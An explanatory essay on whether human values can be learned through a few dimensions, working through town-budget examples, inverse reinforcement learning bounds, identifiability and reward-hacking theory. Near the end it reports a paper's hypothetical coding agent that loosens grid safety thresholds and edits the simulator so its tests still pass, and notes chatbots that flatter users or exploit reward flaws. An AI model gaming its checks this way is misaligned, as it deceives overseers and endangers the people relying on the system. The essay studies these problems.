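# Whether human values can be learned through a few dimensions, and what it takes to identify them across cultures, institutions and choices

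## What does it mean for human values to have few dimensions?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their choices, judgments or behaviour, usually so that a machine can act on the result. A common worry is that human values are too complicated and inconsistent for this to work. In January 2026, Gunnar Zarncke published *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a short post on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the informal discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He argued that alignment would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, if human values were coherent, explicit, fairly stable under reflection and high-dimensional.

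Zarncke argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution forced human motivation through a few narrow bottlenecks. A learner would need an unreasonable number of observations to recover a long list of independent quantities that drive behaviour, but learning may become feasible if their influence first passes through a short list of k quantities. Human values would then be inconsistent because this compression loses detail. Zarncke spent a few hours on the argument and said he was confident in its direction but not in its numbers.

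Whether he is right depends on what "dimension" means, and people use the word for at least four different quantities. We need a little notation to tell them apart.

### Features, weights and rewards

The notation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is a rule giving each outcome a number for how good it is to the person whose values the learner is modelling. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper from which Zarncke took his formula, assumed a simple form for it. They describe each outcome by k features, which are measurable properties scored from 0 to 1, and they take the reward to be a weighted sum of the scores:

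r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_kφ_k(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of feature scores for outcome x, and w is the list of weights, which measure how much the person cares about each feature.

For example, a town might choose between three budgets. One pays for police patrols and cameras, one cuts taxes and local rules, and one funds schools and clinics in the poorer districts. An analyst scores each budget on safety, liberty and equality. Ana, a resident, has weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on these features, and Ben has weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

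| Budget | Safety | Liberty | Equality | Reward to Ana | Reward to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Low tax | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Schools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Ana and Ben agree on every score in the table and still want different budgets, because their weights differ.

Most decisions play out over time, so the theory evaluates policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the total amounts of each feature that the policy is expected to produce, with later amounts discounted. Suppose the town adopts the patrols budget every year and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The discounted years add up to ten, so μ(π) is (9, 3, 4). Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights factor out of the total, and the policy's value is w·μ(π).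 For Ana that is 0.6 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.9. If the town alternates between patrols and schools, starting with patrols, the feature expectations are about (7.1, 3.9, 6.4), and the value to Ana drops to about 6.6. Her weights and a policy's feature expectations are therefore enough to calculate the policy's value to her.

A learner does not know the weights at the start. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone the learner assumes is pursuing it. Abbeel and Ng motivate it with motorway driving. A competent driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and a mild preference for the middle lane, but could not write down the weights. It is easier to infer them from how the person drives. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the features are known from the start and only the weights are unknown.

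Other learners work from comparisons. They show a person two options and record which one the person picks. The usual way to connect such picks to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as the canonical basis for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of their difference in reward:

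P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that Ana will pick each half the time. Her rewards for patrols and low tax differ by 0.27, so it predicts that she will pick patrols about 57% of the time. Multiplying all her weights by ten leaves her ranking unchanged but raises that figure to about 94%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently she chooses as well as what she cares about.

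### Four things called dimension

In its most literal sense, "dimension" means the number of weights left to learn once somebody has fixed the features. In the town it is three. This number is the k in Abbeel and Ng's formula, and Zarncke's calculation uses it too. It depends on how outcomes are described as well as on anyone's values. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares. Listing a reward for every square would take 16,384 numbers, which is the problem's ambient dimension, or the number of coordinates before any reduction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave all the squares in a block the same reward, which left 64 weights. About nine blocks in ten carried no reward, so a version of the learner that was told which blocks mattered had only about six weights to find. The rewards were the same under all three counts.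 The counts fell because whoever drew the blocks and identified the ones that mattered had already done much of the learning.

A different quantity measures how many independent ways people disagree. In a table of rewards with a row for each person and a column for each outcome, the rank is the smallest number of basic patterns whose weighted sums can rebuild every row. If the average row is first subtracted from every row, the rank counts the independent ways in which people depart from the average. Suppose that everyone in the town puts a weight of 0.1 on liberty and splits the remaining 0.9 between safety and equality. Ana gives 0.3 to equality, while her neighbour Carla gives it 0.7 and prefers the schools budget. One number per resident, the weight on equality, then captures all the disagreement, although every resident still has three weights. If everyone agreed completely, the differences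 would have rank zero, however many features the residents cared about. With a reward of this form, the differences never have more dimensions than there are features.

Designers of personalised chatbots often bet on low rank. In the method of *LoRe* (2025), a system learns a reward basis, a small set of reward directions that all users share, and gives each user a short list of weights for mixing them, so that a newcomer need answer only a few comparisons. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a model of this family to a large set of people's choices between chatbot responses and split each user's weights into a common part and a personal part. Deleting the personal part changed the model's accuracy on unseen choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. What remained was one direction common to everybody,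 and that direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each coordinate in which the underlying language model describes a response. Measured disagreement had next to no dimensions, while the thing people agreed on filled thousands of coordinates. (The method did recover personal differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, though weaker differences, or differences of another form, could have escaped it.)

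Researchers who look inside language models count directions. A language model turns a piece of text into a list of a few thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed way of combining those numbers into a single score. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) made a morality direction by subtracting a model's average internal activity over 48 descriptions of bad actions from its average over 48 descriptions of good ones. Scores along that one direction correlated with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios. One reader of Zarncke's post took findings of this kind as support for it. Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, can make it behave badly in general, and one or a few directions often control that change. The reader inferred that morality itself must have very few dimensions.

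That inference has two weaknesses. One is that a model may have other moral directions besides the one that tracks moral ratings. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six detectors, one for each category in moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. In a model with 2,048 internal coordinates, the detectors' six directions overlapped somewhat but spanned five dimensions. Five is also the most that this counting method can return for six detectors, so the result is evidence against a single moral axis but doesn't show how many dimensions a larger set of categories, such as thirty, would span.

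A model may also conflate qualities that people judge separately. When Cho and colleagues varied morality and grammar independently across sentences, people's ratings of the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46, and the model rated well-formed sentences as less grammatical when they described cruelty. Counting directions in such a model could make human values look simpler than they are.

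A second reader of the post raised a more basic objection, that the goodness direction works only because the rest of the model already encodes what goodness is. The model presumably has a direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The reader was thinking of description length, the amount of information needed to specify the values from scratch. Its formal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Zarncke conceded that the description length of each of his dimensions could be high, "but not arbitrarily high".

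The town example shows how much the two counts can differ. Ana's weight on safety is a single digit after a decimal point. But a full statement of the rule that gave the patrols budget 0.9 for safety might be very long, because somebody had to decide whether safety includes floods as well as burglary, and whether to count a crime that people fear but rarely suffer. The gap can also run the other way. If a town has a thousand households and treats the welfare of each as a feature, its reward function has a thousand weights, but the four-word instruction "count every household equally" is enough to set them all.

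*Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, states the best-known thesis about description length: what people want AI systems to want has high Kolmogorov complexity, and any simple goal proposed as all an AI needs is almost certainly wrong. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong post, roughly estimates this complexity at 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes (a hundred megabytes to a terabyte). The low end is based on a small stock of manuals, like those zookeepers and parents read, and the high end on a hundred thick textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. These guesses depend heavily on the assumptions. With unlimited computing power, the human genome and some supporting data, around ten gigabytes in all, would be enough in principle, because one could simulate whole societies and study them. A learner that has already read the internet needs much less extra information than one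 that starts from nothing. All of this is consistent with a small k, because a learner that already has the terabyte may need to find only three more numbers.

### How much data, and whether any amount would do

Zarncke worries about sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. For Abbeel and Ng, an observation is a trajectory, one recorded run of the expert's behaviour, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the expert with, say, 95% probability. More features require more trajectories, and Zarncke estimates that a bottleneck reduces the number of observations needed by a factor of about 200.

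Identifiability is the separate question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one answer, apart from harmless differences. The term comes from econometrics. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed setting aside sampling error by imagining that the analyst knows the exact probability of every possible observation, and then asking what remains uncertain. More observations reduce sampling error, but according to Manski, only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help with failures of identification.

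Suppose the town holds votes on pairs of budgets, and the two budgets in each pair always have the same liberty score. The liberty terms then cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a million votes, an analyst could estimate Ana's weights on safety and equality to several decimal places but would learn nothing about her weight on liberty. If the analyst assumed that everyone's weights add up to one, they could get the liberty weight by subtraction, but that number would depend on the assumption rather than on any evidence about liberty in the votes. A vote on a curfew would be better evidence because the two options would differ in liberty.

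Some failures of identification do not matter. Adding five to Ana's reward for every budget changes no choice probability, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes this ambiguity by requiring the scores to sum to zero, which does not affect the predicted choices. Inferring rewards from behaviour leaves more ambiguity. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, calls the existence of many rewards that fit one policy "degeneracy" and treats it as a key issue. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) stresses that even perfect information about optimal behaviour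 does not remove it.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner's result will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test: ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Abbeel and Ng's learner passes because it is meant to match the expert's performance, which it can do without recovering the expert's true reward. The town's ignorance of Ana's liberty weight is also harmless while the council chooses only between budgets with equal liberty scores, but not once someone proposes the curfew, because the options then differ in liberty.

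Zarncke writes that the bottleneck "helps with identifiability", but the formula he applies is a bound on sample complexity, and a small k does not by itself guarantee identifiability. The town has only three weights to learn, yet under its voting rules one of them can never be learned, however many votes are held. A town with a thousand weights could in principle learn them all if its votes varied every feature independently of the rest, though it would need a great many votes.

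## Which dimensions of value matter for choosing a policy?

The town can ignore how much weight Ana puts on liberty as long as its options have equal liberty scores. More generally, a difference in people's values is policy-relevant if it can change which of the available policies someone prefers, and many differences cannot.

A policy π is worth w·μ(π) to a person with weights w, so the choice between π and another policy π′ depends on

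w·μ(π) − w·μ(π′) = w·(μ(π) − μ(π′))

Weights affect the comparison between two policies only through their product with the difference in the policies' feature expectations. The span of these differences, taken across all available policies, is everything that can be built by scaling and adding them. Any list of weights splits into a part in the span and a part at right angles to it, and the part at right angles adds exactly zero to every comparison. Two people whose weights have the same part in the span will therefore rank the policies identically, even if the rest of their weights differ.

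The span is often small. If we choose one of n policies as a baseline, the other policies give n − 1 differences from it. Subtracting these from one another gives all the remaining differences, so at most n − 1 dimensions of value can matter, however many values people hold.

### Four budgets and ten values

Suppose the town considers a fourth budget, which pays for parks, and the analyst now scores ten values instead of three.

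| Value | Patrols | Low tax | Schools | Parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Liberty | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Equality | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Health | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Learning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nature | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tradition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean water | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

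Dev, a resident who gives every value a weight of 0.1, gets a reward of 0.49 from patrols, 0.50 from low tax, 0.62 from schools and 0.66 from parks. For this decision, three numbers sum up his ten weights: low tax gives him 0.01 more reward than patrols, schools 0.13 more and parks 0.17 more. Anyone with the same three numbers ranks the budgets as he does and, under the Bradley-Terry model, votes with the same probabilities.

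That leaves seven independent ways to change Dev's weights without changing any of his votes. Two are to change his weight on tradition or his weight on clean water, since each of these values has the same score in every column. A third is to change his weights on safety and privacy by the same amount. Their scores add up to 1.1 in every budget, because the cameras that make the town safer also make it less private. Only the difference between the two weights affects the vote, so someone who cares strongly and equally about both will vote like someone who cares about neither, if their other weights match. The other four ways involve combinations of several values that have no everyday name. The dimensions that matter for a decision therefore need not match the values people would name if asked.

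Decision analysts use a practical version of this. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, suggests finding the criteria, when the options are already given, by asking how the options differ in ways that matter.

### More options bring in more values

The manual also shows how quickly such a list can go out of date. Its main character, Fred Jones, wants a toaster that browns evenly and won't burn his daughter's fingers. After buying one, he learns that his wife's friend has a toaster with a rack for warming rolls. His two criteria were too narrow, so he returns the toaster.

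Something similar could happen to the town, with worse results. Suppose the council hires a clever consultant, who finds a company that will buy the waterworks, let the supply deteriorate and pay enough to fund both the tax cuts and the schools. Clean water now differs between the options, so its weight matters. If the consultant also finds a street design that makes the town safer without cameras, safety and privacy no longer change together, and the council needs both weights. Eleven suitably varied policies would make all ten weights matter.

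The number of policies alone is a poor guide to how many dimensions matter, though. Abbeel and Ng point out that one can make a new policy by tossing a coin at the start to decide which of two existing policies to follow. The new policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of those of the two existing policies. Changing the coin's bias gives infinitely many such mixtures, but none of them adds a dimension. A more capable decision-maker can add dimensions because it can find policies that shift one feature without shifting the others in the usual proportions.

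*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies which parts of a reward function a designer can safely leave out. It calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable, but one that leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen is, because it rewards cleaning only the attic more than cleaning the other two rooms.

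The first proxy is safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose the robot can also clean a room with some probability. The proxy assigns 0.6 to a 60% chance of cleaning the attic, and 0.5 to cleaning the kitchen for certain with a 50% chance of cleaning the attic. The robot would choose the first policy, although the owner values it at 0.6 and the second at 1.5.

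Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Once the policy set includes all randomised policies, a proxy that expresses any preference is either hackable or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help. With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the policies do not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often each visits every situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition. On a line there is only one relevant dimension, so a proxy with any preference is either right about every pair of policies or wrong about every pair that matters.

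This definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or no learning algorithm would encounter the pair. The theorem shows that simplifying a reward function is risky when there are many policies, but not how large the risk is.

### Variance is not importance

Researchers often estimate how many dimensions values have by counting how many are needed to explain most of the variance in some data. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes doing this for the goodness of possible actions, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The commenter guesses that a few components, perhaps fewer than ten, would explain most of the variance. Even if that is right, the components that explain little variance may matter most for a decision.

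Suppose survival in the town depends on clean water, and every resident gives it a weight of 0.6. Half the residents, the liberty camp, give liberty 0.3 and equality 0.1. The other half, the equality camp, swap those two weights. For simplicity, the other seven values get zero. Subtracting the average weights leaves zero for water and plus or minus 0.1 for liberty and equality. One component, the trade-off between liberty and equality, then explains 100% of the variation between people, and water doesn't contribute to it.

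A planner who keeps only the values that vary would drop water from the reward function. Selling the waterworks scores 0.1 on water and 0.9 on both liberty and equality.

| Option | Liberty camp, true reward | Equality camp, true reward | Liberty camp, water left out | Equality camp, water left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Schools | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
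| Sell the waterworks | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Because the planner left out water, the sale ranked first for everybody, when it would have ranked last with water included. The planner therefore picked the option both camps like least, despite modelling all the disagreement in the town perfectly.

The planner could avoid this mistake by keeping the average weights as well as the component, but this requires estimating the average weight on water, which the planner cannot do from votes on the existing budgets.

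Variance across options can mislead in the same way. Suppose water changes in only one decision out of a thousand, when it drops by 0.7. Liberty and equality each have an average weight of 0.2 and vary in every decision, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the three vary independently, water accounts for about 2.4% of the variance in reward, and an analyst who kept only enough dimensions to explain 95% of the variance would discard it. Yet in that one decision, the loss of water lowers each resident's reward by 0.42, more than liberty and equality together could make up at their average weights.

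### An optimiser with an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of the planner's mistake. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

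Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise one in the proxy. Their second theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually reduces the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce that condition, because each further gain in a favoured attribute is worth less compared with what it uses up.

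Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 5, 7 and 5, a total of 18, and cannot fall below zero. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. At first, shifting resources into revenue can raise the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two scores are zero, where the floor limits the damage. The total is then 14.1.

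One of the model's three remedies is to make the robot keep constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

Another option is to let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot might severely damage an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, because the only safe response is to switch it off at once. It works if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the ones in the proxy. The person should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources, and update the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much.

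The third remedy combines the other two and, under extra smoothness assumptions, reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the example, these are revenue, at 1, and diversity, at 7. Trading one for the other brings both to 5 and reaches the optimum in a single step.

A robot can thus do as well as possible with a two-dimensional objective at every moment. But a person still has to know the sensitivities of all L attributes to pick the right two each time, so the method moves the burden of knowing what matters from the robot to the person without reducing it.

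The weakest assumption is that all good things compete for the same resources. Goods left out of an objective sometimes arise as by-products of pursuing it. A comment on *On the fragility of values*, a post about how much small errors in values matter, points out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. Another comment adds that many apparent values, perhaps including autonomy, are only means to something else. If a list of ends is complete, leaving out such a value would do no harm, because an agent pursuing those ends would still have reason to protect the means.

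### How bad is a missing value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took the most pessimistic view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth, and that losing a single value could ruin it. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which would spend the rest of time replaying one optimised experience. He also imagined a mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one value is critical in this way, though not that all of them are.

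In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted values are neglected because they compete for resources, whereas in Yudkowsky's examples the remaining values lose their worth without the missing one, even if nothing is taken from them. Whether that can happen depends on how values combine. If ten equally weighted features each score 0.9 and one drops to zero, their average falls from 0.90 to 0.81. If worth is the product of the ten scores, it falls from 0.35 to zero. A weighted sum of separate features for novelty, pleasure and so on cannot represent this, so a learner would need a feature that already combines them. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that some values multiply, but the essay leaves most of the supporting argument to his other writing and gives no way to tell how many do.

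A simple bound supports a more hopeful view. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every option, choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε of true reward, because the proxy reward is at most ε too high for the chosen option and at most ε too low for the best one. Abbeel and Ng similarly note that if the known features miss part of the true reward, their learner does worse than the expert by at most a constant multiple of the largest amount missing in any state.

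The word "largest" matters because a proxy that fits well on every option people have met so far can have a large error on a new one. In the town, leaving out water lowers the reward of every existing budget by 0.48, which doesn't change their ranking, but it lowers the reward of the sale by only 0.06. Adding 0.27 to the proxy for every option reduces the largest error to 0.21, so the bound limits the loss to 0.42. The actual losses, 0.36 for the liberty camp and 0.38 for the equality camp, are within that limit, but the town has still sold its waterworks.

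*On the fragility of values* makes the related argument that human values are fragile at the stage of defining them. Once they are completely stated, adding a foreign goal may do little harm, because an agent maximising the sum would still produce a good world if satisfying the foreign goal required little sacrifice of those values.

Limiting how hard an agent optimises also helps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that is rewarded for raising its proxy but penalised for departing from harmless default behaviour. It proves that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough for some proxy to do better than the default if the penalty is strong. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. Developers already do something similar when they keep a chatbot close to its original model during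 training or stop the training early. These limits also rule out some of the best outcomes.

Without such limits, Marklund and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch any one loophole, but there are too many to list in advance. Their main theorem is that a safe fixed objective needs at least D/p bits of information about the true reward, where D measures how hard it is to single out a safe outcome and p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. If D is 10 and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least ten million bits.

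That theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. A second version assumes the same about groups of similar outcomes. A reward function with k known features is close to the opposite case, because k weights determine the reward of every outcome. So the theorem would not apply if human values really did depend on only k known features. But those features would have to capture what people care about in outcomes that no one has seen yet, and a strong optimiser is likely to reach some of those outcomes.

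## How much data does a known set of dimensions save?

The factor of 200 in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* comes from a theorem about imitation. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner falls short of the expert's total reward by at most ε if it sees m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, log is the natural logarithm, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the town). Zarncke set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 and compared ten features with a thousand, first for γ = 0.9, where roughly the next ten steps matter, and then for γ = 0.99, where roughly the next hundred do.

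For ten features and γ = 0.9, the fraction is 20/0.0001, or 200,000. Multiplying it by log 400, which is about 6.0, gives 1.2 million demonstrations. With a thousand features, the fraction is a hundred times larger and the logarithm rises to 10.6, which gives 212 million. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies both figures by a hundred, to 120 million and 21 billion. At either value of γ, a thousand features require about 177 times as many demonstrations as ten, a ratio Zarncke rounds to 200. He writes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

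The theorem shows that these numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, although he calls them necessary. A learner may need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested their learner in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that involved hitting as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, they found that the learner picked up each style from its single two-minute recording. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1.9 million recordings. Since the formula can overshoot by this much, the ratio between two of its outputs is weak evidence of how much data a bottleneck saves.

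The tolerance is also stricter than the 10% Zarncke describes. His ε = 0.1 is an absolute amount of total reward, which can reach 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so 0.1 is only 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. Setting ε to 10% of the maximum makes ε(1 − γ) equal to 0.1 for both values of γ. A thousand features then take 2.1 million demonstrations instead of 21 billion.

### Where the factor of k comes from

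The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the m demonstrations. Multiplying each feature's total by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, the chance that one feature's scaled average differs from its true value by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²m).

The chance that at least one of the k averages misses by more than τ is at most k times the chance for a single average. This step, the union bound, puts k inside the logarithm, so multiplying k by a hundred adds only 4.6 to the logarithm.

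Abbeel and Ng require the list of estimates to be within ε/2 of the true list in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If all k estimates are off by the same amount, this distance is √k times that amount, so each estimate must be within ε/(2√k) of its true value. With ε = 0.1, that tolerance is 0.016 for ten features and 0.0016 for a thousand. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. This is why k multiplies the logarithm.

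But the learner needs only a small error in the value of a policy, not a small Euclidean distance. The error in value is a weighted sum of the errors in the features. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in value cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the worst case is a person who puts all the weight on the feature with the largest error. Suppose the estimates for safety, liberty and equality are each off by 0.05. Ana's weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so her error in value is at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.05. It would still be at most 0.05 if she spread the same total weight over a thousand features, each off by 0.05.

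Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), used this to get rid of the factor. Their learner chooses a policy as if playing against an opponent who picks the weights that make the policy look worst compared with the expert's. It needs only

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most ε/3, and smaller if the learner's other calculations are inexact. With ε′ = ε/3 and the original settings, the two theorems give these numbers of demonstrations:

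| γ | Features | 2004 theorem | 2007 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.99 | 10 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 21 billion | 191 million |

Going from a thousand features to ten now reduces the data needed by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 177. The figures for ten features hardly change, because removing the factor of ten roughly cancels the factor of nine from dividing ε by three. Nearly all of the original saving came from an inflated figure for a thousand features.

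The newer theorem requires weights that are zero or positive, so Syed and Schapire allow for dislikes by listing every feature a second time with its sign reversed. This roughly doubles the number of features and raises the count from 1.9 million to 2.0 million. After hearing from Abbeel, they also believed their count applies to the 2004 algorithm, though they did not prove it.

With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the newer theorem requires about 19,000 demonstrations for a thousand features at either horizon, which is probably still too many. Brown and Niekum found a way to certify a policy with several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier guarantees of this kind required. They consider how well each possible set of weights explains what the demonstrator did, instead of guarding against every set. This requires a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator is more likely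 to choose better actions, with probabilities given by a specific formula.

### When the number of features matters more

The saving is small partly because the weights have a fixed total, as they would for someone who makes room for each new value by caring less about the others. If instead only the Euclidean length of the list of weights had to be at most 1, a thousand equal weights could be about 0.032 each and add up to almost 32. If every feature estimate were then off by 0.05 and the errors all added up, the estimated value of a policy would be off by 1.6. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take a thousand times as many demonstrations. Part of this increase is only a matter of units, since the total reward at stake could also be 32 times larger while ε stays the same.

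The amount of data needed also depends on what the learning is for. Both imitation learners need relatively little data because they only have to match the expert's feature totals, not find the weights. Matching the totals works as long as the learner faces the same situation as the expert. If the town has to choose between budgets that nobody has demonstrated, it needs the weights.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how many demonstrations it takes to recover the weights on k features from an expert who chooses better actions more often but not always. The total squared error in the weights, with errors counting for more if they affect behaviour more, shrinks in proportion to k/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The paper also proves that, when actions have predictable consequences and the expert fits the model, no method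 can beat this rate by more than a constant factor, even if it starts with a rough estimate of the weights. Cutting a thousand features to ten therefore cuts the demonstrations needed by a factor of about a hundred, because there are a hundred times fewer weights to get right.

Similar results hold for comparisons between pairs of options. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) measures error by the average squared mistake in the predicted difference in reward between the two options. If the Euclidean length of the weights is limited, the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of features, and a lower bound again shows that no method can do much better. If the sum of the weights' absolute values is limited instead, the paper proves a bound in which the number of features appears only inside a logarithm,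 but under this bound halving the error takes four times as many comparisons rather than twice as many.

So Zarncke is right about the direction of the effect, and his factor of 200 is not far off, if the aim is to know someone's weights precisely. But the number of known features hardly matters for doing about as well as an expert in the same situation.

### A bottleneck in the answers

A bottleneck can also make learning harder when it lies between people's values and what they tell a learner. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Wenjun Cao, 2025) models human feedback in two stages. A person compresses what they truly want in some context, called the target, into a judgment, and then expresses that judgment as an answer. The learner sees the answer and the context but not the target. The capacity C is a limit on the average information an answer can carry about the target, set by whichever stage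 lets less through.

Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each calling for a different action, and any wrong action counts as a complete failure. Cao's bound then becomes

chance of failure ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M

Take 1,024 targets and answers that carry one bit each, the most that a choice between two options can reveal. Measured in bits, log M is 10 and log 2 is 1, so the learner fails at least 1 − 2/10 = 80% of the time. (In this example the truth is even worse. A single yes or no lets the learner pick the right target at most twice in 1,024 tries.)

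The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Cao concludes that, when capacity and the complexity of values are fixed, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". He suggests this may help explain why chatbots trained on human feedback still flatter users or exploit flaws in their reward.

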